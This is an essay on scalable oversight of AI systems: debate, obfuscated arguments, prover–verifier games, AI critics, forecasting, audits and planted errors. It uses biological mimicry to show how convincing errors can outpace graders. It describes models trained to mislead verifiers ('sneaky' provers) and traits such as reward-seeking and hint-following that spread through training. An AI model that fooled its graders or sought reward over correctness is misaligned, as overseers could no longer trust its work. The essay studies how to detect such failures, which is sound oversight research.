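Reading a story is a favourable case for debate, because one sentence can settle the question and the judge cannot see the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser assigned at random to a right or wrong answer. But when the judge already had all the information, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial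 Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people with strong prior opinions to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10% over a single adviser, and helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics. None of these trials involved a research plan or a strategy whose merits were still unknown.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the receipts example, the honest system can always tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano (2020) pointed out in *Debate update* that this may not hold for harder questions. In the problem of obfuscated arguments, a debater can build an argument of many plausible steps that leads to a false conclusion. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but be unable to find that step.

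Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. If the opponent has to pick a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the judge will examine a sound one and accept the false conclusion. If the judge instead rejected any long argument that the opponent claimed had a hidden flaw, opponents could make the same claim about correct arguments, and true conclusions that need long arguments would also lose. The debater making the false argument does not have to know where the flaw is either, so training on wins could favour such arguments without any plan to deceive.

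*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then has to point to an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give every step 99%. The prover can't show that any one step should have a higher probability, because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. Hiding a flaw from the estimator therefore no longer helps the prover if the prover can't find the flaw itself.

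The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step has to hold is not stable. If a chain has 100 independent steps, a 99% chance that each is right gives the whole argument a 37% chance of being sound, while 99.9% gives it 90%. Few people or programs could tell those two estimates apart. A conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence, most of which could fail without changing it, is more likely to be stable. Many arguments about strategy are chains, so the result may not cover them. It is also a theorem about idealised debaters rather than a result from a trial with people.

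A persuasive error can also win a debate for simpler reasons. If the two debaters are copies of one language model, they may share a blind spot, so neither raises the objection. The debate may also end at a claim the judge can't assess well. For example, splitting a proposal into parts doesn't help much if the last part is "this technique will still work on more capable systems", which experts disagree about.

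### Training for reasoning that a weaker checker can follow

Instead of adding an opponent, developers can train a system to write work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They had first found that training a system only to get the answer right could make its reasoning harder to follow. Their alternative was a game between two kinds of prover, which write solutions, and a smaller language model called the verifier:

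1. The verifier learns from examples to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again, this time including both provers' new solutions, and the game repeats.

The sneaky prover is meant to produce convincing errors. Each round gives the verifier new ones to learn from, so the helpful prover should end up reasoning in a way that makes errors hard to hide. Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training had used only the small verifier's judgement.

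People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same process taught the helpful prover to be clear and the sneaky prover to mislead, so a clear style is not always safe to trust. The helpful prover's style is evidence of correctness only while wrong solutions in that style are hard to produce, and the sneaky prover showed that training can produce some. Developers would release the helpful prover, but they need known answers to train it, because otherwise they cannot tell which solutions to reward.

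Training for legible solutions also led to lower accuracy than training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, suggest using two models to avoid making the solver worse. One learns to solve problems as well as it can, and the other learns to rewrite those solutions so they are easy to check, while keeping the same answer. But the second model has to keep the answer even when it is wrong, so the method depends on the rewrite leaving the flaw visible. If a smooth rewrite skipped the faulty step, graders would probably miss the error.

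The prover–verifier game is therefore most useful when the flaw is a wrong step that the grader can recognise once it is set out plainly. It would help less with a research proposal that has an unrealistic premise, because the premise may still sound reasonable when stated clearly.

### AI-written critiques

A critic is simpler than a debate because it only comments on work that already exists. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a language model write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. McAleese and colleagues later trained critics to review code. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, people preferred the critics' comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and the critics found more bugs than the reviewers did.

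Critics also invent faults. In McAleese and colleagues' experiments, people working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones, because they could reject some of its false alarms. The number of faults a critic invents also depends partly on what its training rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov's code models, for example, raised many false alarms when the reward for confirmed bugs was too high.

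The false alarm rate matters a good deal when most work is right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and a critic flags 80 of these. If it also flags 20% of the 900 right ones, it raises 180 false alarms, and only 31% of the programs it flags are wrong. A grader who checks a dozen flagged programs and finds that eight are right might start to ignore the other flags, including the justified ones. If the false alarm rate falls to 5%, 64% of the flagged programs are wrong. In both cases, less than 3% of the unflagged programs are wrong, compared with 10% of all the programs.

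The best critiques are ones a grader can check without trusting the critic. For the "/safedir" program, "path handling may be insecure" is nearly useless, since a critic could write it about any program of this kind. "Ask it to open a file in /safedir-private" is hard to fake, because a grader can try it in a few seconds and see whether the fault is real. Critiques of research proposals can rarely be this specific. If a grader can't tell a damaging objection from one that only sounds damaging, the critique gives them a second thing to judge without helping them judge the proposal.

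A critic may miss flaws most often when it shares training with the model that produced the work. Models in Hong's trial preferred their own output, so a model reviewing its own proposal may be lenient. Saunders and colleagues also found that a model may have relevant knowledge about a flaw but leave it out of its critique. It can therefore be worth asking the critic for a plain verdict as well, and looking harder at any work it rates poorly without giving a reason.

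### Predictions settled later

A grader can also ask the system to make predictions that can be tested later. If the system argues that a new training method works, it could predict the result of a particular experiment before anyone runs it. The tone and layout of its report can't affect the result, and the system can't copy an answer that doesn't exist yet. If its work is wrong, its prediction can be correct only by luck or because its reasoning is right about that particular question, so this test is harder to fake than most evidence.

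A scoring rule can reward honesty about uncertainty over the confident tone that wins approval on first reading. One common rule penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The expected penalty for saying 70% is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The expected penalty for saying 100% is higher, at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30.

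A system can still earn a good forecasting record it doesn't deserve by making safe predictions, or vague ones that fit many outcomes. A developer can also produce many sets of forecasts and show only the successful ones. Out of 1,000 sets of random answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will be entirely correct. The grader should therefore choose the questions, record every answer, and score them all. Even then, it takes about 50 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who guesses. Predictions about the same market or model are seldom independent, so a real test may need more.

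Researchers can avoid the wait by testing models on past events. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the broad directions of the fields but were far behind on concrete approaches. Researchers who use this method have to make sure the model has not already learned about the later events. The comparison also rewards proposals for resembling what people went on to do, even though another approach may have been better.

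Citations have a similar weakness, because each one records another researcher's approval. *TastyBench* (2025) found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. If a paper is wrong but convincing, researchers who believe it may cite it too, so waiting for citations does not remove the mimicry. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals with peer reviewers' scores for soundness. The reviewers have read the finished papers, so they know more than someone who sees only a proposal, but they too can accept flawed work that looks right. Hindsight guards better against mimicry when it relies on a later event, such as a measured result, that doesn't depend on anyone being persuaded.

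The main drawback is delay, since a wrong strategy may take ten years to fail, even if a wrong forecast about an experiment may be discovered within a week. Approval training needs scores soon after the system writes an answer, so developers will tend to use forecasts that resolve quickly, and the system may become good at those without improving on the slow ones. If a system gives persuasive but wrong long-range advice, people may act on it and developers may replace the system before the first outcome is known.

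### Is checking easier than producing?

Each of these methods assumes that a person, given some help, can judge work they could not have produced. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022), who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended this assumption by arguing that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many areas, including formal problems, games, consumer products and academic research. A person can see who won a chess game without being able to play like the winner, and reviewing a paper takes far less time than writing it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case of work that is easier to check than to produce.

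Results from tasks with clear measures support this view. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They used benchmarks to determine which methods worked, so nobody had to judge whether the agents' reasoning sounded right. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can hand such "number-go-up" tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result.

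Measurement can also expose a poor result, however the work is described. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique that matched a recent human one. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking work can be harder than producing it. A programmer can write a simple program and know that it has no backdoor, because the programmer didn't put one in. Confirming the same about a stranger's program may mean examining all of it, because a backdoor could be anywhere. A strategy can be similarly hard to check, because one false assumption can ruin it, even if the text doesn't mention that assumption. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that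 automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks of this kind, because flawed human judgement lets their errors pass.

Peer review supports Leike's side less than it seems to. It takes less work than doing the research, but that doesn't make it accurate, and in *TASTE*, researchers who gave proposals a quick reading agreed little with one another about them. frmsaul accepts a version of this objection, since people still have to decide which metrics are worth improving, and some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to quantify.

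*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) suggests why both sides can point to good evidence. Models designed a series of experiments on eight fixed research problems, a separate agent ran them, and the score depended on what the experiments achieved. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human expert. Its compute multiplier was 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental computing to reach the same score, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The same companies can therefore produce models that are close to chance at predicting which proposals experts prefer and models that beat experts at designing experiments. The two benchmarks test different skills, since *TasteVal* supplies the problem, while the judgements in *TASTE* are partly about whether the problem is worth solving. They also use different evidence, because *TasteVal* scores measured results and *TASTE*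 relies on experts' opinions.

Checking research often means doing some of it. A grader comparing two proposals can learn more from a small experiment on each, with the prediction written down beforehand, than from another hour of reading. These experiments take far more work than reading, but less than carrying out both projects. A small experiment may be impossible for a strategy that a company can try only once, or for a claim about AI systems that nobody has built. The grader then has to decide how much to rely on a judgement that could be wrong.

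## Keeping checks reliable as errors and graders change

A good check can stop working once its results affect training, because the remaining errors are the ones it misses. Graders can also change, by becoming stricter or by looking at something new. Mimics in nature and the organisms they deceive also adapt to each other, and how the deceived organisms respond largely determines whether the mimics stay rare.

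### A brake that needs a responsive receiver

Mimicry can work less well as mimics become more common, because a predator that keeps finding harmless prey behind a warning pattern has less reason to avoid that pattern. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (Falk, Webster and Rubenstein, 2026) distinguishes this form of negative frequency dependence from a simpler advantage of being rare. In many damselfly species, some females look like males. Mating can take hours, so a female may benefit if males leave her alone. If these females succeed by passing for males, their success depends on their ratio to real males. But males may instead learn to look for whichever form of female they meet most often. Each form's success then depends on its share of all females, not on its likeness to males.

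Graders may miss an AI error because most similar-looking work is correct, or because that kind of error is so unusual that they have never learned to recognise it. General suspicion can limit the first kind of error, but graders need examples to catch the second.

The starting case from the earlier calculations shows how much depends on the grader's response. With 10% of the work wrong and the threshold at −0.10, the grader accepts 98% of right work and 54% of wrong work, so right work is only 1.8 times as likely to pass. Suppose that training proceeds in rounds and makes accepted kinds of work more common. Suppose also that errors are three times as easy for training to find as right answers, perhaps because one trick works on many tasks. Then in each round

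new odds of wrong work = old odds × 3 × (share of wrong work accepted / share of right work accepted)

If the grader never changes the threshold, the odds grow by a factor of 3/1.8, or about 1.65, every round. The table compares this grader with one who recalculates the best threshold after each round and one who always uses the stricter midpoint.

| Rounds of training | Wrong work, threshold fixed at −0.10 | Wrong work, threshold adjusted every round | Wrong work, threshold fixed at 1.00 |
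|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 | 23% | 20% | 3% |
| 5 | 57% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 94% | 27% | 0.04% |

With the lenient fixed threshold, errors take over. The grader who adjusts becomes stricter as errors spread, until correct work is three times as likely to pass as wrong work. At that point, about 27% of the work is wrong, and the grader accepts 93% of correct work and 31% of errors.

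The strict fixed threshold does better still, although it rejects 16% of correct work. The adjusting grader makes the fewest mistakes on each batch, but it does not account for how accepting work now affects later work, so it becomes less strict whenever errors become rare. If accepting an error is ten times as bad as rejecting correct work, an adjusting grader keeps errors near 3.5%.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The adjusting grader knows the true share of errors after every round, which in practice requires gold labels. Errors also stay three times as easy to find and never start to look better. If the separation fell from 2 to 1, the adjusting grader would hold errors at 61% instead of 27% and would reject 47% of correct work. A fixed threshold wouldn't be safe against that change either, because errors that look better can eventually pass any standard based on the same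 features.

The calculation also leaves out that training can favour whatever is already common. A system learns only from the answers it gives, so a common error has more chances to earn reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" to describe how a system's starting behaviour affects later training.

### Frozen and retrained reward models

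If developers train a reward model once and don't update it, its scores reflect the outputs that people rated before training, even as the system starts to produce outputs unlike those. Christiano and colleagues found a problem of this kind in their Atari experiments. When they gathered feedback only at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

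Developers can instead collect ratings of recent outputs and retrain the reward model, much as Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier each round. But if the grader in the calculation above adjusts the threshold only once every five rounds, errors rise from 10% to 57%. The grader then becomes very strict, and five rounds later only 3% of the work is wrong. This low error rate leads the grader to become too lenient, and errors rise to 67%. The swings grow because each new threshold suits work that the system has stopped producing. Real training won't necessarily behave this way, but the example shows why an occasional large correction can be worse than frequent small ones.

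Retraining also does little about blind spots if the same hurried people provide the new ratings, so some of the new outputs need gold labels. These labels also help to decide when to retrain. If the reward model separates right from wrong answers well on outputs from the start of training but poorly on last week's, it is due for retraining.

### Traits that spread without being the target

A reward model that is kept up to date on correctness may still promote habits that nobody has thought to measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training setups. They want to give researchers a shared basis for testing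 the informal arguments that dominate discussion of the subject.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Working out what a grader wants can earn reward on any task, while a trick that exploits one test earns reward only where that test appears. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. Adding more kinds of task may therefore eliminate narrow tricks but still encourage reward-seeking.

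The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's o3 responded more to what graders reward as training went on. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this during a training course, using published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

A trait can also spread just because it tends to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes under selection. If each answer either has the trait or lacks it, and an update doesn't change which answers have it, then

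change in the trait's share = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, *ω* is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Suppose 20% of answers agree with a hint from the user. An update makes these answers 1.4 times as likely and the others 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.4 − 0.2 = 0.08, so the share that agrees rises from 20% to 28%.

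In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small language model on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with a hint suggesting one of the answers, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. They varied how often the hints were right during training, then tested the resulting models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Those trained on hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time hardly responded to the wrong hints. A random hint would be right 25% of the time, so the models did not learn to follow hints that were no better than chance.

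Following the hint is easier than doing the arithmetic, and the habit spread because the hint was often right. Developers might prevent such habits by including enough tasks on which the shortcut fails. The result may partly reflect the model's size, since a model that is better at arithmetic has less to gain from hints. The Price equation accounts for changes between saved versions of a model but does not forecast them. In a second experiment, however, internal features that accompanied correct answers before training generally grew stronger early in training, so measuring which features accompany correct answers beforehand may give some warning of which ones will strengthen.

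### When an extra check is worth making

Graders who can't tell from an item's appearance whether it is right can look more closely before they decide. Similarly, a bird unsure about an insect can peck at it and leave the rest if it tastes bitter. In *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022) studied wild birds in six parks in Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto, Japan, to test when they do this.

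At each park, the researchers put out mealworms for four days on small coloured squares, 4,800 in all. Some contained bitter quinine (the originals) and the rest only water (the mimics). The share of mimics ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and each park in a city had a different share. For comparison, they also put out the same number of harmless mealworms on squares of another colour.

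In a study by He and colleagues, birds tasted and rejected the most mealworms when harmless mimics made up 40% or 60% of the mealworms that looked alike. The researchers had predicted this because colour is least informative when about half of the prey is bitter. A bird can simply avoid the prey when nearly all of it is bitter, or eat it without tasting it first when nearly all of it is harmless.

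The results only partly support this explanation. In Kyoto, the share of attacked mealworms that birds rejected also peaked at intermediate proportions of mimics. But in Nanning, it was highest when there were no mimics and lowest when there were only mimics, as one would expect if birds simply drop whatever tastes bitter. Each city also had only one park for each proportion of mimics, so differences between the parks could explain part of the pattern.

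The same reasoning gives graders a rule. Let *q* be the chance that a particular item is wrong, given how it looks. Without a further check, the expected loss is *qc* if the grader accepts the item and (1 − *q*)*b* if the grader rejects it, and a sensible grader picks the smaller. A check that always finds the truth removes this loss, so it is worth making when it costs less than

min(*qc*, (1 − *q*)*b*)

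Suppose a grader loses 10 points for accepting a wrong item or rejecting a correct one, and 2 points for checking an item. The grader should check items with between a 20% and an 80% chance of being wrong. If accepting a wrong item loses 100 points instead, the range widens to between 2% and 80%, and the check is most valuable at about 9%. Someone reviewing a program that guards private files should therefore look closely even when the program is probably right.

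This rule is for decisions about single items. It doesn't keep the grader's estimates up to date, because a new kind of convincing error will first appear in work that looks safe, which a grader following the rule won't check. The grader also needs to audit a random sample of accepted work, however good it looks.

### How much work to audit

If a share *q* of accepted work is wrong and an auditor examines *n* random items, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2%, a sample needs 149 items to have a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If the auditor recognises only half of the errors, the sample needs 299 items for the auditor to have the same chance of finding one.

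| Share of accepted work that is wrong | Items needed if the audit catches every error | Items needed if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The figures also help to interpret an audit that finds no errors. If a perfect auditor examines 149 items and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 2%, but it could easily be 1%. A 1% rate may be far too high for an error that could let an intruder into a system, so deliberately chosen inputs are a better way to look for such errors.

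Detecting a change in the error rate requires checking more items than finding a first error. An auditor needs about 1,140 items from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller organisations may have to combine several months of audits, and further training could have changed the model by then.

The auditor should choose the items after the system has finished its work and should not reveal them in advance. The auditor should also use a different check from the grader's. If a reviewer approved the "/safedir" program after two easy tests, an auditor who repeats those tests will approve it too. In the column for audits that catch half of the errors, it matters which half they catch. An auditor who misses half of each kind of error will eventually find every kind, but one who always misses the same kind will never find it,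 however many items the audit covers.

### Planting known errors

Auditors can estimate how many errors they miss by planting known ones. Suppose a team mixes 50 wrong programs into the programs a reviewer checks, and the reviewer catches 30, or 60%. If the reviewer also finds 12 real errors, there were probably about 20, of which 8 got through. This estimate is rough because, with 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, which implies between 17 and 26 real errors.

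The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch 90% of crude planted errors but only 40% of real ones, and they find 12 real errors, the team would estimate a total of about 13 when there are about 30. The best errors to plant are probably ones that fooled earlier graders and were discovered later. A team can also train a system to produce convincing errors, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky prover, or ask people to insert errors, as McAleese and colleagues did when training their critics. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the work.

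Planting errors can also help reviewers catch real ones, because people tend to miss things they seldom find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues found that people had raised their threshold for reporting a target, not become worse at telling the images apart. The formula for the best threshold gives a similar shift when targets are rare. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep reporting targets more readily afterwards.

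In the earlier calculations, a grader with a separation of 2 who knows that 2% of the work is wrong accepts 83% of errors. Adding 89 planted errors to every 1,000 items raises the share of wrong work to 10%. A grader who treats these like any other error then accepts only 54% of the real ones, but also rejects 1.8% of correct work, up from about 0.2%. The method works only if graders care as much about missing a planted error as about missing a real one. Otherwise they have no reason to change their threshold.

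### Eggs like signatures, and tests that change

Some hosts of brood parasites make themselves harder to imitate. Cuckoo finches lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, including the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird that raises the chick unless it recognises the egg and throws it out. Each female prinia lays eggs that look alike, but colour and markings vary widely between females, so a cuckoo finch whose eggs match one female's will fail to match many others. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Choi and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier simulations estimating that prinias would reject about half of the cuckoo finch eggs laid at random in their nests.

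If a grader always uses the same tests, a trick that works once will work every time, just as one forged egg would fool every prinia if they all laid the same egg. Suppose a trick passes 3 of 10 possible tests. If the grader always uses the same one of those 3, the trick always earns approval. If the grader picks one of the 10 at random each time, the trick passes only 30% of the time. Suppose also that wrong answers are three times as easy to find as right ones, and that right work passes 95% of the time. Random testing then multiplies the odds of wrong work by 3 × 0.3/0.95, or about 0.95, in each round, so the trick slowly becomes rarer instead of spreading as it would with the fixed test.

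The variation has to affect what the trick relies on. Changing the folder's name in the "/safedir" test would catch a program that had memorised the name, but not one that only compares the first characters of a path. A test with a neighbouring folder whose name starts the same way would catch both. When tests change, though, a change in the pass rate may come from the tests rather than the system. Keeping one small secret set of tests unchanged allows versions of the system to be compared.

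### What happened when simulated tests adapted

Eicher simulated both fixed and changing tests on artificial "models" whose beliefs each have a test score and a true value. By his formula, about 10% of beliefs initially score well but do harm, even when the test is good, with a correlation of 0.8 between score and value. Eicher calls these beliefs deceptive, meaning only that their scores don't match their values.

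In later versions, beliefs came from three clusters. One was useful and scored well, one was nearly neutral, and one was harmful but scored as well as the useful one. Under a fixed test, when the harmful cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. These percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the deceptive share also includes beliefs from the other clusters that score well and do harm. When the harmful cluster supplied 50%, the final deceptive share was 55%. Average true value fell to about zero when the harmful cluster supplied 30%.

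Eicher then adapted the tests to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. On its own, this lowered the average true value by 0.06 and did not clearly change the test scores. He suggests that the new questions may have temporarily disrupted the population. Another plausible explanation is that the new questions measured true value no better than the old ones.

Gradually improving the evaluator, so that its scores correlated more closely with true value, reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered test scores, and its benefit to true value was uncertain. Combining adaptive tests, a better evaluator and random changes in beliefs between generations worked best. The combination raised true value by 0.12 and cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points, while test scores stayed about the same.

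The simulation therefore suggests that replacing questions helps little unless the evaluator also gets better at telling good answers from bad. But Eicher compared each change only with the unchanged baseline and did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are needed. In the simulation, beliefs are separate units whose effects add up, every evaluator has the same criteria, and new beliefs appear at random. In real training, a language model's abilities depend on one another, its graders differ, and gradient updates are not random, so the size of the effects, and perhaps even their direction, could differ.

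### Checks that stay out of training

Prinia eggs carry fine, scribbled lines that cuckoo finch eggs lack. Dixit and colleagues used a statistical method to sort photographed and measured eggs by species. It correctly identified 91% of prinia eggs and 86% of cuckoo finch eggs, mostly from measurements that reflect these scribbles. But prinias seem to ignore the scribbles. When the researchers painted them on cuckoo finch eggs and put the eggs in prinia nests, the birds rejected 65%, compared with 57% of eggs painted with blotches and 62% of eggs painted only with water. The experiment covered just 44 nests, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Prinias may be unable to see such thin lines.

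If prinias don't reject eggs for lacking scribbles, cuckoo finches gain nothing by laying scribbled eggs, and researchers can still rely on scribbles to tell the two species' eggs apart. If prinias began rejecting eggs without scribbles, selection would favour cuckoo finches that lay scribbled eggs, and the difference might become less reliable. Similarly, a check on AI work can stay informative because the system isn't rewarded for passing it. Once passing becomes part of the reward, training favours everything that passes, including errors the check cannot detect. A system's visible reasoning also becomes a less reliable guide once training rewards it for looking acceptable.

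A check can become a target even if it never appears in the reward. Developers who use it to filter training data or to choose between many versions of a system also select for whatever it misses, just as hidden tests become less reliable when they are repeatedly used for selection. The filter in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment selected for what it missed in this way.

If a check reliably finds a serious fault, keeping it out of training means giving up a way to remove that fault. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows an unwanted trait. This may work well, but the system could learn to avoid whatever the penalty measures and keep the fault in another form. A second measure of the same trait, one that works differently and is not used in training, would show whether that had happened.

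When a check kept out of training finds a problem, developers can look for the cause and change the tasks, instructions or ratings that produced it. If they instead adjust the system until the check stops finding anything, they can no longer tell whether they have removed the fault or hidden it. Each such adjustment makes passing the check less informative, so it makes sense to record how many decisions the check has influenced. After enough decisions, developers could add the check to the reward and replace it with a new held-out check.
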